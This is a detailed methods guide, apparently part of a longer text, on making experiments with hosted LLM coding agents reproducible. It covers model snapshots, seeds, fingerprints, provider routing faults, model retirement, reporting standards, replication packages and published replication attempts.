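By May 2026, OpenAI had also marked the seed setting as deprecated in its API reference, along with the system fingerprint, a code that identifies the server configuration behind a response. GPT-6 models can reason and call tools together only through the newer Responses API, and a developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports finding no way to set a seed there. A coding agent built on these models therefore probably can't set a seed.

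Bjarnason and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 did not make agents' scores any steadier, so a team that can't set a hosted model's temperature loses little repeatability. But the team also can't match the temperature used in an older study, so a difference between the two results could come from that mismatch.

### Requests that go somewhere else

In 2025, a third Anthropic bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much larger context window. The bug affected about 0.8% of requests from 5 August. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server type.

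The effect on an experiment depends on how the misrouted calls are spread across attempts. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. If whole attempts were misrouted at a 0.8% rate, only about 4 in 500 would be affected, but they would be affected throughout. If instead each of an agent's 30 calls per task had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about 21% of attempts, or 107 out of 500, would include at least one misrouted call. At the worst hour's rate, sticky routing would misroute 80 whole attempts. If the agent normally solved half of those 80 tasks and misrouting reduced that number by a quarter, it would lose 10 tasks, two-thirds of the planning step's apparent gain.

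Providers can also reroute requests deliberately. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a smaller "mini" version answered users' remaining queries after they reached their usage limit. Developers often use such products through ordinary accounts, so a study participant could be moved to a weaker model during a long session without the experimenter knowing. OpenAI's API may also process a request at a different service tier than the one requested. The response includes the tier used, so a team that measures speed should save that field.

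An intermediary can also change requests before they reach the model. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored one of the settings that control reasoning effort when it passed requests to Claude models. Since then it has passed the setting on for Claude 4.6 and newer. A team that used this setting to ask one of those newer models for high effort in May and again in July would have sent identical requests but probably received different amounts of reasoning.

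### Restricted access

Some models are available only to approved users, so most researchers can't check results obtained with them. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview by invitation for defensive security work. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biology, to approved organisations, and requires separate approval for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

Access can also be partial. OpenAI's automatic filters for cyber and biology misuse block some GPT-5.6 requests and pause others for several seconds while they review the output. OpenAI acknowledges that the filters sometimes interfere with legitimate work, and it keeps revising them. In a benchmark that includes security bugs, an agent could fail a task because a filter stopped it, and might succeed at the same task a month later. The team should count blocked requests separately from wrong fixes in both arms of the experiment.

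### Snapshot names, seeds and fingerprints

| Identifier | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot name | Keep requests on one set of weights | Prevent server faults, changed filters or retirement |
| Seed | Ask the server to repeat its random draws | Guarantee the same answer |
| System fingerprint | Reveal that the configuration has changed | Identify the change or bring back the old version |

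Anthropic promises that a snapshot does not change and is the same on every platform. This is a strong promise about the model's weights, but it doesn't extend to behaviour. One of the bugs in 2025, for example, affected Anthropic's own API but not other companies' platforms.

OpenAI describes its seed parameter as a best effort to make answers repeatable. Answers can differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, because shared servers introduce rounding differences. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, says responses generally become less repeatable as the permitted length grows. This is a problem for agents, which generate a lot of text.

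A fingerprint is most useful during an experiment. Suppose the team saves it with every response and finds that it changed after the third of six runs. If the team interleaved the arms, it can calculate the planning step's gain before and after the change. If the two gains clearly differ, the overall average describes neither period. For example, a gain of 4 points before the change and none afterwards would average 2. The team can't send the later requests to the earlier configuration, so its only remedy is to rerun everything on the current one.

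OpenAI (2023) explains in its original guide to fingerprints that they also change whenever the customer changes the request settings. Two arms with different output limits would therefore have different fingerprints on an unchanged server, so the team should compare fingerprints over time within each arm. OpenAI expected to update its configuration a few times a year, but Baltes and colleagues describe the fingerprint as changing frequently.

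### What to report about the model

Baltes and colleagues require the paper itself to state the exact name and version of the model or tool, the date of the study, and every setting the researchers configured that affects the output. They also require the purpose, data and procedure of any fine-tuning, which is further training on the researchers' own data. They recommend reporting the settings left at their defaults, any fingerprint or checksum, relevant properties such as context window size, and the reasons for choosing the model. If a commercial tool hides some of this, researchers should report what they can see and acknowledge that the missing details limit reproducibility.

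Exact run dates let readers check whether a known fault could have affected a result. If a paper on Claude Sonnet 4 gives only "August 2025" as the date of its runs, readers can't tell whether they came before or after the faulty configuration of 25 August. If every response has a time stamp, the authors can also repeat the analysis without the affected days.

Only recommending that teams report default settings seems too lenient for reasoning effort, which can matter more than any setting the team chose. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka set a good example by reporting that they set no reasoning level in their 584 runs, and that for two of their models this meant the highest level.

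The guidelines' own sample statement, for a GPT-4 model on Azure, gives a temperature, a seed and a fingerprint. A study of a current model may have none of these to report. The planning team could write:

> We ran both versions of the agent on Claude Opus 5.5, under the fixed name claude-opus-5-5, through Anthropic's own API from 5 to 16 October 2026. Both versions started each task within a few minutes of each other. We set the reasoning effort to high, capped each response at 32,000 tokens, and left all other settings at their defaults, which we list in the appendix. The API does not accept a custom temperature for this model. Anthropic has said that it will not retire the model before 22 September 2027. Once the model is retired, readers will still be able to check our analysis from the saved responses, but not to rerun the agent.

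If the team uses a model that still accepts a temperature setting and sets it to 0 for reproducibility, the team should report that reason and say that the choice may have lowered output quality.

### Saving the raw outputs

Although a team can't preserve a hosted model, it can archive the model's raw outputs, which Baltes and colleagues recommend as one of several safeguards. For a coding agent, that means saving the final code change for each attempt, the full record of calls and tool results, and whatever the provider returned with each response, such as the model name, service tier and time.

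With this archive, the team can redo any step that follows the model's work. If an audit a year later finds that 40 of the 500 tasks have faulty tests, the team can run the saved changes against corrected tests and recalculate both pass rates without querying the model again. To do this, it must also have saved the projects' code and the test environments. Other researchers could apply a different statistical test or search the records for copied fixes.

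Researchers can't use the archive to test a reworded plan or to add tasks, because both need new output from the model. If the team made only one run, nobody can make more to see how much the score varies.

Researchers have to keep the copy on their own storage. For example, OpenAI scheduled its hosted tools for saving prompts and running evaluations to shut down on 30 November 2026, so a team that had left its prompts there needed to move them before then.

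### Finishing before the model does

A hosted model can become unavailable before a paper that uses it gets through journal review. Baltes and colleagues, for example, submitted their paper on 26 August 2025 and revised it on 27 February, 5 May and 11 June 2026. If the paper had reported an experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they would have lost access to the model eight days before the first revision, and with Claude Opus 4 they would have lost access four days after the last.

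A team can therefore check the provider's retirement page before choosing a model and prefer one released recently. It can also run the extra conditions that reviewers are likely to ask for, such as the control with equal computation, while the model is still available. However, faults that a provider fixes in the first weeks after a release can spoil early runs, as with GPT-6 Sol's image bug. Waiting a few weeks and then working quickly is a reasonable compromise.

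Large experiments sometimes can't finish before the model snapshot they use is retired. If a snapshot has three months left and the experiment needs five, the team has to choose another model or a smaller design before starting, because running half the experiment on one model and half on its successor wouldn't answer the research question.

### Rerunning the control

Suppose the control scored 51% in March and the long plan scored 54%. In September the team tests a shorter plan for the reviewer, and it scores 56%, which looks better than the long plan until the team reruns the control and gets 54%. The provider has probably changed something that helped every version. The short plan's gain over the control is 2 points, compared with 3 for the long plan.

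Even this comparison assumes that the long plan would still gain 3 points in September. To compare the plans properly, the team has to rerun all three versions together. Rerunning the control and the long plan at six runs each costs another $6,600, which is a good reason to test likely variants the first time.

In one of their studies, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared a bigger model with day-old runs of a smaller one instead of rerunning the smaller model. They did not control the endpoint, and if it had changed overnight, the change would have looked like an effect of the bigger model. The finding is probably right, because one day is a short gap and the gain was far too large to be chance, but the same comparison would be hard to defend after six months.

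Running the control at the start and end of an experiment is an easy way to check for drift, but it often misses small changes. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, two single runs have to differ by more than about 4 points to be significant at the 5% level, and the model's true score has to move by about 6 points for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Two similar scores therefore don't show that the model stayed the same.

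### For and against an open-weight baseline

Baltes and colleagues recommend that studies also include an open-weight model, mainly so that others can still reproduce the results after a provider changes or retires its hosted model. Researchers can store the weights and publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that shows whether a copy is identical. Baltes and colleagues give the example of a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and start with one command.

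A team can also run an open-weight model on its own machines as a stable comparison for the hosted one. If the team repeats its experiment and the hosted model's score has moved by 8 points while the local model's has barely changed, the cause is more likely to be the hosted model than the grader or the test machines, which both models share. The team can control temperature, seed and batching for the local model, which it can no longer do with many hosted models.

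The objections are serious. The most important is that the open model may be weaker than the hosted one, and a technique can affect weak and strong models differently. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka quote the study of harness design by Fan and colleagues, which describes planning as "an accuracy scaffold for weaker models" and "a cost saver for stronger models". The planning team could therefore find a 5-point gain with its open-weight model and none with the hosted model. That gain would be easy to reproduce, but readers could learn little from it about the product that customers use.

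Hardware is another obstacle. At one byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 70 gigabytes of memory before it processes any text, and a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000. Smaller laboratories often quantize a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to shrink it. Quantization changes the output, so Baltes and colleagues recommend reporting the method and the number of bits. Many researchers instead rent access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, and lose much of the benefit of open weights. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did this. They pinned the model names, but the hosting companies chose which build to run and the researchers have no record of it, so another team that downloaded the published weights could not tell whether it had the same setup.

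Developers often publish a model's weights but not its training data, so a researcher using an open-weight model may be no better able to rule out contamination than one using a hosted model.

Whether the baseline is worth the effort depends on the claim. A study needs more than one model anyway to show that planning helps coding agents in general, and one of them may as well be a model that others can rerun. A company that wants to know whether planning helps its own customers, who all use one hosted model, learns little from an open one and can reasonably leave it out. The recommendation allows this if the authors explain the omission.

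A team that includes an open-weight model should run both versions of the agent on it, with and without planning. If it runs only the control, a later researcher can check the control's score but not whether planning helps, which was the point of the experiment.

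## What to report and publish

Once a provider retires the model used in an experiment, other researchers can examine only the paper and whatever files the authors saved. Baltes and colleagues therefore specify whether many items belong in the paper (including its appendices) or in the supplementary material. The planning team's supplementary material will mainly be a replication package, with the code, data, prompts and logs that let others check or repeat the study. If a conference's page limit leaves no room for an item in the paper, putting it in the package is better than leaving it out.

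| Subject | In the paper | In the replication package |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the model | Must: which model did what, and at which stage. Should: why the team used it | |
| Model | Must: exact version, chosen settings, dates | Should: default settings (here or in the paper) |
| System | Must: the architecture, the agents' roles, a summary of the tools, any configuration files used | Should: source code, full tool descriptions, the configuration files themselves |
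| Prompts | Must: representative examples. Should: how the team developed them | Must: every prompt |
| Logs | | Should: the full record of each attempt, including any plans |
| Limitations | Must: the threats that apply to this study. Should: what the team did about them | |

### The role of the model

If a study uses models in several roles, its authors should declare each role separately. Baltes and colleagues give the example of DevBench, a code completion benchmark for which GPT-4o wrote the tasks, nine models attempted them and o3-mini scored the answers. Readers can then ask whether o3-mini favoured GPT-4.1, one of the nine, because OpenAI made both.

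The planning team is unlikely to forget to name the model inside its agent, but it might forget the models it used for other work, such as writing analysis scripts or sorting failures into categories. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) is a good example of a full declaration. It describes the agents under study and separately states that the authors built the harness and analysis scripts with Claude Code, using Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and had Opus 5.5 critique the draft.

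The ACM's 2026 authorship policy requires authors to describe any use of AI in the research itself in the methods section. It doesn't require them to disclose AI help with proofreading or other writing, and neither do Baltes and colleagues. Acknowledgements are a poor place to disclose AI use because readers skip them and conferences with anonymous review often remove them. Some authors don't disclose it for fear that reviewers will think less of the work, and Baltes and colleagues cite evidence that disclosure can reduce trust in authors.

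### The system and its tools

ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot can use the same model and give quite different answers, because Copilot adds material from the user's project to each request. Authors therefore have to describe everything between the user and the model. For an agent, that includes which tools it could call and who or what it interacted with. If they sent prompts straight to the model, they must state that too.

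The package should contain the exact text that describes each tool to the model, because the wording and even the order of these descriptions can affect which tool the model picks. Configuration files, such as a project's standing instructions to the agent, should be reported as carefully as prompts because they steer the agent in the same way.

Authors who measure speed must report whether they ran the model on their own machines or in the cloud, and name the hardware or service tier.

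### Prompts and how the team developed them

Most prompts in an automated experiment come from a template, a fixed text with gaps that the harness fills in for each task. The team must publish the template with some filled-in examples. If code assembles the prompt as the agent runs, the team must instead publish that code or the rules it follows. The team must also state whether the prompts contain worked examples and, if so, explain in the paper how it chose them. The package should preserve the exact formatting of the prompts, because formatting alone can affect the scores.

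Readers also need the history of each prompt to judge whether both versions got equal effort and whether the team tuned them on tasks outside the 500. A changelog with one line per revision is enough, and it should note any revisions that a model suggested.

Guidelines differ on how many prompts to publish. Navarro and colleagues, who wrote guidelines for research on human-computer interaction, recommend choosing which prompts to disclose by how central they are to the paper's claims, taking into account authors' time, costs and page limits. Baltes and colleagues recommend publishing all prompts, with exceptions for privacy and confidentiality. A replication package has no page limit, which removes one reason to be selective. The stronger objection to selective disclosure is that authors can misjudge which prompts are central. The planning team, for example, might leave out a reminder about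 patch format as too minor, when it could be the real cause of the gain.

In *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026) also ask for every prompt word for word. They say authors must justify a prompt's structure or phrasing, while Baltes and colleagues only recommend explaining how prompts came about and tell reviewers not to expect a reason for each word. Korn and colleagues based their rule on a survey in which 55% of reviewers called such a justification essential, so reviewers are divided. Baltes and colleagues' approach seems better, because people often find a wording by trial and error and may invent a reason for it afterwards.

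### Logs

Baltes and colleagues distinguish two kinds of log. An interaction log contains the prompts and responses. A runtime trace lists each tool call in order, with its inputs and result, and shows which configuration files the agent actually used. Researchers should publish both where they can.

The logs could change how the planning team interprets its result. Suppose the planning version solves more tasks, but the logs show that it abandoned its plan within a few steps on 200 of the 500 tasks. Following the plan can't explain any gain on those 200, but the extra reasoning done while writing it might. In that case, a simpler change to the prompt could work as well.

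Researchers should publish agent records in a documented open format if one fits. Otherwise, they must describe the format and name the tool and version that produced the records. A common format makes it possible to compare agents. Bouzenia and Pradel converted the records of three coding agents into one format and published 120 runs containing 2,822 exchanges with a model.

Logs of successful attempts contain solutions to the benchmark's tasks, so if a team publishes them, model developers may collect the solutions as training data. The guidelines don't discuss this drawback. It matters little for SWE-bench Verified, whose solutions are already public. A team using a private benchmark could give its logs to researchers on request instead of publishing them.

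### Limitations

Authors must discuss how run-to-run variation affects the results, whether they tested other models or repeated the work later, and whether test material could have leaked into training data. Private tasks can also leak into a later model's training data if the team sends them to a hosted model whose provider trains on customers' requests. Authors should also justify the resources they used, for example by reporting tokens or costs.

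Baltes and colleagues cite a review by Evertz and colleagues of 72 papers on security and software engineering. All the papers had at least one pitfall specific to language models, and their authors had discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls.

Robillard and colleagues propose replacing the standard categories of validity with a discussion of the trade-offs in a study's design. For example, the planning team could write that it chose a hosted model because its customers use one, even though others won't be able to rerun the experiment once the model is retired.

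### A good methods paragraph and a poor one

The planning team could describe its system like this:

> We tested whether a planning step raises the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that a coding agent solves. The versions with and without this step both ran on Claude Opus 5.5 (claude-opus-5-5) from 5 to 16 October 2026, with the settings listed in Section 3.2. Our harness gives a single agent the bug report and three tools: file search, a file editor and a command line with no internet access. The planning version first asks the model for a plan of up to 300 words, and the harness includes it in every later request. Both versions have the same token limit per task. The prompts contain no worked examples. We revised each version's prompt eight times, using 40 tasks from outside the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 suggested two of the revisions to the planning prompt. We ran each version six times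 on all 500 tasks, without altering the benchmark, and counted a task as solved if the project's tests passed. We wrote the analysis scripts with Claude Code. Appendix A shows both prompts. The replication package contains the harness, the tool descriptions, all prompts with a changelog, and the full log, final code change and any plan from each of the 6,000 attempts.

Many papers contain something closer to this:

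> We implemented our approach on top of a state-of-the-art LLM. The agent first generates a plan and then executes it with a set of tools. We carefully engineered the prompts for best performance and set the temperature to 0 to ensure reproducibility. Our approach solves 54% of the tasks, compared with 51% for the baseline. We will release our code upon acceptance.

The second paragraph names neither the model nor the dates of the runs, so readers can't check whether a known server fault affected them. If "best performance" means performance on the 500 test tasks, the prompts may be fitted to those tasks. The unnamed tools may have included internet access, which would have let the agent download published fixes. Readers also don't know whether the baseline is the same agent without a plan or a different system, or how many runs the 54% represents. If another team built an agent that writes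 plans and found no gain, nobody could tell whether the original result was wrong or the new agent was too different from the original.

### Confidential code, participants and closed products

Suppose a bank lets the planning team test its agent on 60 bugs in the bank's own software. The team must remove personal identifiers from anything it publishes, replace the bank's code with placeholders and mark every place it changed. It must also explain how it protected the data, including whether it sent the bank's code to a hosted model's provider. Readers can still see from a log full of placeholders what the agent did and in what order, but they can't check whether its fix was right. The team should therefore also publish data that others can check, such as its runs on public tasks.

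Studies of how developers use AI must normally publish their full logs. If the logs are too sensitive to publish, the paper must at least summarise the prompts and responses. Removing names may not be enough to hide participants' identities. If a participant works on an open-source project, anyone can search for a line of code from the log and find out who wrote it. Researchers should agree with participants before the study on what to publish.

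When a study uses a closed commercial product, the vendor limits what authors can report, and they must acknowledge any missing details as a limitation. Some vendors publish their system prompts (the standing instructions to the model), though these change between releases. Claude Code's internal prompts are proprietary, but its plans are short documents that users can open, so a team studying planning could save every plan. If a product uses the surrounding project as context, researchers can save the exact state of the code with version control. They can also use an open-source agent such as OpenCode instead if their research question allows it.

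### When a gap means revision and when it means rejection

Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to look in the appendices and the package before concluding that something is missing. A missing version, prompt or log normally calls for a minor revision. A missing limitations section, or one so general that it could belong to any paper, may call for a major revision. Rejection is rarely right unless so much is missing that reviewers can't judge the method, or the gap hides a deeper problem.

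A reviewer often can't tell whether missing information hides a problem until the authors supply it. In the poor paragraph, the team can easily add the model name, but may find it harder to say where it tuned its prompts. If it tuned them on the 500 test tasks, the experiment is flawed, and the team has to rerun it on other tasks or weaken its claim. The guidelines don't cover authors who have lost the information. If a team never saved its prompts and the provider has since retired the model, no revision can repair the paper, and the reviewer has to decide whether the remaining evidence is worth publishing.

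For confidential or proprietary parts, Baltes and colleagues give reviewers three principles:

- Testing a system whose workings are hidden is a valid contribution.
- The less others can inspect the system, the weaker the contribution.
- Researchers must fully disclose their instruments, such as metrics and scoring guides, even if they can't disclose the thing they studied.

By these principles, the planning team could publish a study of a commercial agent whose inner workings are secret, but not a study that scored the agent's work with a secret grading prompt.

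A reviewer who suspects that authors hid their use of a model should tell the editor or programme chair. The response depends on what the model did. Failing to disclose that a model reworded a sentence is negligible, but failing to disclose that it generated the reported data is serious.

### What papers report in practice

Korn and colleagues examined 286 papers on automating software engineering with language models, published from 2022 to 2025 at the field's three leading conferences. They then surveyed people who had served on the programme committees that review submissions to those conferences.

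| Item | Papers that reported it | Reviewers who called it essential |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | 92% | 98% |
| Exact version | 16% | 82% |
| Description of the prompts | 66% | 88% |
| Exact prompts | 58% | 69% |
| Reasons for the prompt design | 51% | 55% |
| Prompts as a threat to validity | 22% | 61% |

Korn and colleagues suggest that page limits explain some of the gaps, but page limits can't explain the largest, the missing exact model version, which takes only a few characters to report. Some authors may not know that a provider can change the model behind a name, or may think the difference negligible. Reviewers also seem not to insist on details they call essential, since these papers passed review.

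Given publication delays, most of the papers were probably written by mid-2024. The survey percentages come from 89 of the 612 people invited, and those who care about prompts were probably more likely to answer. The 58% counts prompts printed in the paper, so it may miss those in a replication package, where Baltes and colleagues want the full set. Korn and colleagues counted a version as exact only if it identified a specific snapshot, usually by date. That rule doesn't work for newer papers, because some fixed snapshots now have undated names.

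Their own paper shows how easy it is to leave a declaration incomplete. They name the three model snapshots they used to screen papers, report the temperature and include the prompt. But they mention only in the acknowledgements that Gemini 2.5 and ChatGPT also helped with data extraction, and they give no details.

Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, inspected 640 papers from 2020 to 2025, along with their code repositories, for seven kinds of reproducibility fault.

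| Fault | Example | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Access and legal | No licence, or reliance on a proprietary model | 35.9% |
| Code and execution | No code, a dead link or missing scripts | 35.5% |
| Versioning | "Latest" given as the version | 32.2% |
| Environment and tooling | No list of required software | 21.1% |
| Model | Missing prompts, settings or weights | 9.2% |
| Data | A dataset that others can't obtain | 8.0% |
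| Documentation | Missing or vague instructions | 3.6% |

Only 13.3% of the papers had none of these faults, and the true share may be lower. Siddiq and colleagues report that 199 papers did not specify their exact prompts, yet they recorded a model fault, which includes missing prompts, in only 59. They found no mention of hardware in 572 papers but recorded an environment fault in only 135. They also judged code by reading it, and code that looks complete may not run.

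The share of papers with versioning faults rose from 12.5% in 2022 to 40.8% in 2025, while the share with code faults fell from 44.1% in 2023 to 31.4% in 2025. These trends are uncertain because the papers from 2024 and 2025 come mainly from the three leading conferences, while the earlier ones also include journals, smaller conferences and preprints.

Korn and colleagues found that 84% of the papers they reviewed lacked an exact model version, while Siddiq and colleagues found versioning faults in only 32%. The results probably differ because Siddiq and colleagues also searched the repositories and accepted less exact names.

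Researchers who use a model as an assistant, rather than studying it, leave different information out of their reports. Gomes, Selb and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering*, reviewed 50 studies in which models did research work such as labelling data or screening papers. All but two named the model, but 29 reported no limitations of using it. The reported benefits were often the researchers' reasons for choosing a model, not measurements of whether it saved time or matched human judgment in that study.

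### A scale for replication packages

Siddiq and colleagues propose a Reproducibility Maturity Model to supplement the badges that conferences award to replication packages. It rates a package on access, software environment, versions, ease of running and licences, and sorts packages into four levels:

- At level 0, parts are missing or the versions are unknown.
- At level 1, the package works when the paper comes out, but may stop working when other software changes.
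- At level 2, everything runs automatically with fixed versions, permanent storage and clear licences.
- At level 3, an independent team has also rerun the whole study and obtained the same results.

Authors can use a scale like this to see what to improve next, but it suits hosted models badly. Level 2 requires models to be permanently stored under a licence that allows reuse, so the planning team's experiment on Claude Opus 5.5 can't get past level 1, however carefully the team packages it. If the team also runs both versions of the agent on an open-weight model, that part of the study could reach level 2.

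The level 3 checklist requires that others can reproduce the results exactly. An agent's score varies from run to run, so the planning team could fail this test even if its finding is correct. A fairer test would be whether the new estimate of the gain is compatible with the old one, given the uncertainty in both. Siddiq and colleagues have not tested whether packages at higher levels are easier to reproduce. They placed 13.3% of the papers they reviewed at level 2 because they had found no faults in them, but they did not rerun the studies.

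## Replicating a published study

Suppose the planning team publishes its 3-point gain, and another laboratory wants to know whether to rely on it. The laboratory could rerun the team's scripts, write its own planning step, or try planning on a different kind of bug. A failure to reproduce the gain would mean something different in each case, so a replicator first has to work out what has changed since the original study.

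### What a replication can change

*Understanding replication of experiments in software engineering* (Gómez, Juristo and Vegas, 2014) sorts the changes a replication can make into four groups: the protocol, the operationalisation (how researchers turned their ideas into treatments and metrics), the population of people or programs, and the experimenters. A literal replication keeps all four as close to the original as possible. An operational replication changes at least one, and a conceptual replication keeps only the hypothesis.

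| What changes | In the planning experiment | What agreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same team reruns its scripts on the same snapshot | The first result was not chance |
| Protocol | Other Python tasks of the same kind | It did not come from one particular setup |
| Operationalisation | A differently worded plan | It holds for other forms of planning |
| Population | Bugs in Java projects | It holds for other kinds of program |
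| Experimenters | Another team runs the scripts | It did not depend on who ran them |
| Everything but the hypothesis | Another team builds its own agent, tasks and measure | The idea survives a new test |

Gómez and colleagues advise starting with close replications while researchers know little about which conditions matter. Kitchenham and others prefer new materials because a close replication also copies the original's mistakes. If the original scoring script drops timeouts, everyone who reruns it will drop them too.

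According to *A Model-Based Approach for Specifying Changes in Replications of Empirical Studies* (2022), some researchers use one term for different types of replication, and others use different terms for the same type. A list of changes from the original study is therefore more useful to readers than a label.

Carver proposed reporting guidelines in 2010 that ask for such a list. As Carver, Juristo and colleagues (2014), in *Replications of software engineering experiments*, summarise them, a replication report needs four kinds of information:

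- the original study's questions, participants, design, materials, context and results;
- the replication's motivation, its changes to the original, and how much contact its authors had with the original researchers;
- the results that agree with the original and those that do not;
- any conclusions that only the studies taken together support.

Contact with the original researchers matters because they confirm their own results more often than other researchers do. *Lessons learned from replicating a study on information-retrieval based test case prioritization* (2022) cites a survey in which 82% of internal replications agreed with the original, against 26% of external ones. The original researchers know details missing from the paper, but they also have a reason to want agreement, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

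### Why a changed model fits neither ACM definition

The ACM's definitions of reproduction and replication cover the measuring system as well as the materials, and in an LLM study that system includes the model. A reproduction requires the original materials and the same system and operating conditions, while a replication requires independently developed materials and a different system. If a laboratory runs the planning team's scripts after the provider has replaced the model, its study is neither, because it uses the original materials on a different system.

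The scheme of Gómez and colleagues handles a rerun on a changed model better. They count the software that applies a treatment as part of its operationalisation, so the rerun is an operational replication. But the replicators did not choose the change and may not notice it. If they find no gain from planning, the original result may have been wrong, or it may have been right for a model that nobody can run any more.

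### Five studies that would run

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat many published experiments. They collected 85 papers from 2024, 78 from the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) and seven from ASE, a conference on automated software engineering. The seven ASE papers had artefact badges, which conferences award after reviewing a paper's materials. OpenAI models appeared in 69 of the 85 papers. At first inspection, 18 of those 69 had complete, runnable materials, but only five proved fit to rerun.

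The researchers put each of the five in a container to fix its software versions, and a co-author reviewed the setup. They did not contact the original authors, so they tested only the published materials. They repeated each experiment up to 30 times or until the cost reached $500. The reruns cost about $590 in total.

They then checked whether each original value looked like another run of the same experiment. They gave the observed runs random weights, calculated percentiles from the weighted runs, repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. They considered an original value likely to be reproducible if it fell between the averaged 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

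| What the original study tested | Reruns | Original values within the 95% range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | 15 | None | Not reproduced |
| Summarising code | 30 | None | Not reproduced |
| Writing regular expressions | 30 | 5 of 26 | Not reproduced |
| Finding vulnerabilities in C and C++ | 30 | About two-thirds | Partly reproduced |
| Parsing logs | 30 | 25 of 32 | Partly reproduced |

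No study reproduced completely.

The original translation study reported that 79.9% of translations from Python were correct. The reruns gave a range of 45.6% to 55.3%, and the best of the 15 reached 56%. For translations from Go, the original figure was 85.5% and the reruns gave a range of 50.1% to 54.5%. Run-to-run variance can't explain gaps this large.

The cause is still unknown. The original paper named the model only as GPT-4, and Angermeir and colleagues chose the snapshot `gpt-4-0613`, which may not be the one behind the original scores. They also had to build the environment that runs the translated programs, and a mismatch there could make correct translations fail. The original score could also have been wrong. The reruns show that a reader can't reproduce the 79.9% from the published materials, but not that GPT-4 got worse or that the original study contained a mistake. The replication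 also couldn't test OpenAI's promise that a fixed snapshot stays stable, because too few papers had named one.

The log-parsing study, which tested a tool that turns raw log lines into templates, specified an exact model version. Angermeir and colleagues recalculated two metrics on 16 datasets. Seven of the original values fell outside the range of the reruns, most by very little. On Windows logs, for example, the original score was 0.857 and the lowest rerun score was 0.862. The largest gap they list was on Mac logs, where the original score was also 0.857 but the lowest rerun score was 0.912.

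Even a perfect rerun should miss a few of the original values. If the original were one more run of the same system, each of its values would fall outside the range of 30 reruns about 6% of the time (2 in 31). With 32 values, that is about two misses.

The test also doesn't measure the size of a miss. The log parser's scores barely vary, so a difference that no user would notice counts as a failure. In the vulnerability study, the precision of one configuration ranged from 50% to 82% across reruns. The original 75.2% fell within that range, but so would almost any plausible figure. Angermeir and colleagues advise caution about that success.

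The code summarisation study proposed adding facts about the code to the prompt and found that this worked better than a simpler prompt. In the reruns, on a possibly newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method kept a slight lead for Java but did worse than the simpler prompt for Python and PHP.

The failure to replicate the regular-expression study is harder to interpret. Its paper specified the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the released code did not, and Angermeir and colleagues ran a later version. They also had to reconstruct the missing evaluation code. The 21 misses are therefore weak evidence about whether the original figures were right for the original model. The broad trends still held, such as higher scores when the model had more attempts.

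### Why the others failed

Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had materials too incomplete to repair. Eight did not even name the model. Among the 18 that had looked fit to rerun, Angermeir and colleagues found these problems, often several in one package:

| Problem | Packages affected |
|---|---|
| Missing files, such as scripts or modules | 6 |
| Unspecified or conflicting versions of other software | 6 |
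| Faulty code, such as file paths that exist on only one machine | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
| Missing instructions | 4 |
| Code that would not execute | 2 |
| No handling of errors during long runs | 2 |
| A discontinued outside service | 1 |

Most of these faults could spoil any computational study, and only retired models are specific to commercial LLMs. The paper counts "at least four" studies affected by retired models in its text but lists five in its table. A team can prevent most of the other faults by asking a colleague to run the package on a clean machine before submission.

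A small omission can block part of a replication. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated most of a study of how models use feedback to fix Python code. It had to leave out one research question because the original study used 100 randomly drawn tasks and did not publish a list of them. Drawing 100 new tasks was possible, but any difference in score might then have come from the change of tasks.

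Angermeir and colleagues also looked for features associated with success, such as a fixed model version or a comparison of several models, and found none. A sample of five studies could reveal only a very strong pattern. Angermeir also co-wrote the LLM guidelines, and the study tests some of the guidelines' reporting advice, but it can't show whether following it makes a result easier to reproduce.

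### What an artefact badge is worth

The ACM awards papers three kinds of badge. An "available" badge means the authors have archived their materials permanently. An "evaluated" badge means reviewers have judged the materials functional or, at the higher level, reusable. A "validated" badge means a separate study has obtained the paper's results.

About a year after the conferences, Angermeir and colleagues checked the papers with badges. Eight of those with the reusable badge, about half, no longer met its requirements. Four had incomplete materials, three had materials that did not work, and one lacked adequate instructions. The study's breakdown by conference adds up to 15 reusable badges, but its text gives 16.

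Most of the packages had not changed since 2024, so either the reviewers had missed faults or the packages' dependencies had changed. The ACM leaves the review procedure to each conference, so an outsider can't tell which happened. Siddiq and colleagues compared badges with faults across their 640 papers and also concluded that badges do not guarantee that code runs or will keep running.

A badge for availability or reusability is a sign that a study's materials existed and that a reviewer once looked at them, but it is not a judgment of the results. The translation and regular-expression studies both had an evaluated badge, and neither reproduced.

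### Deciding what counts as the same result

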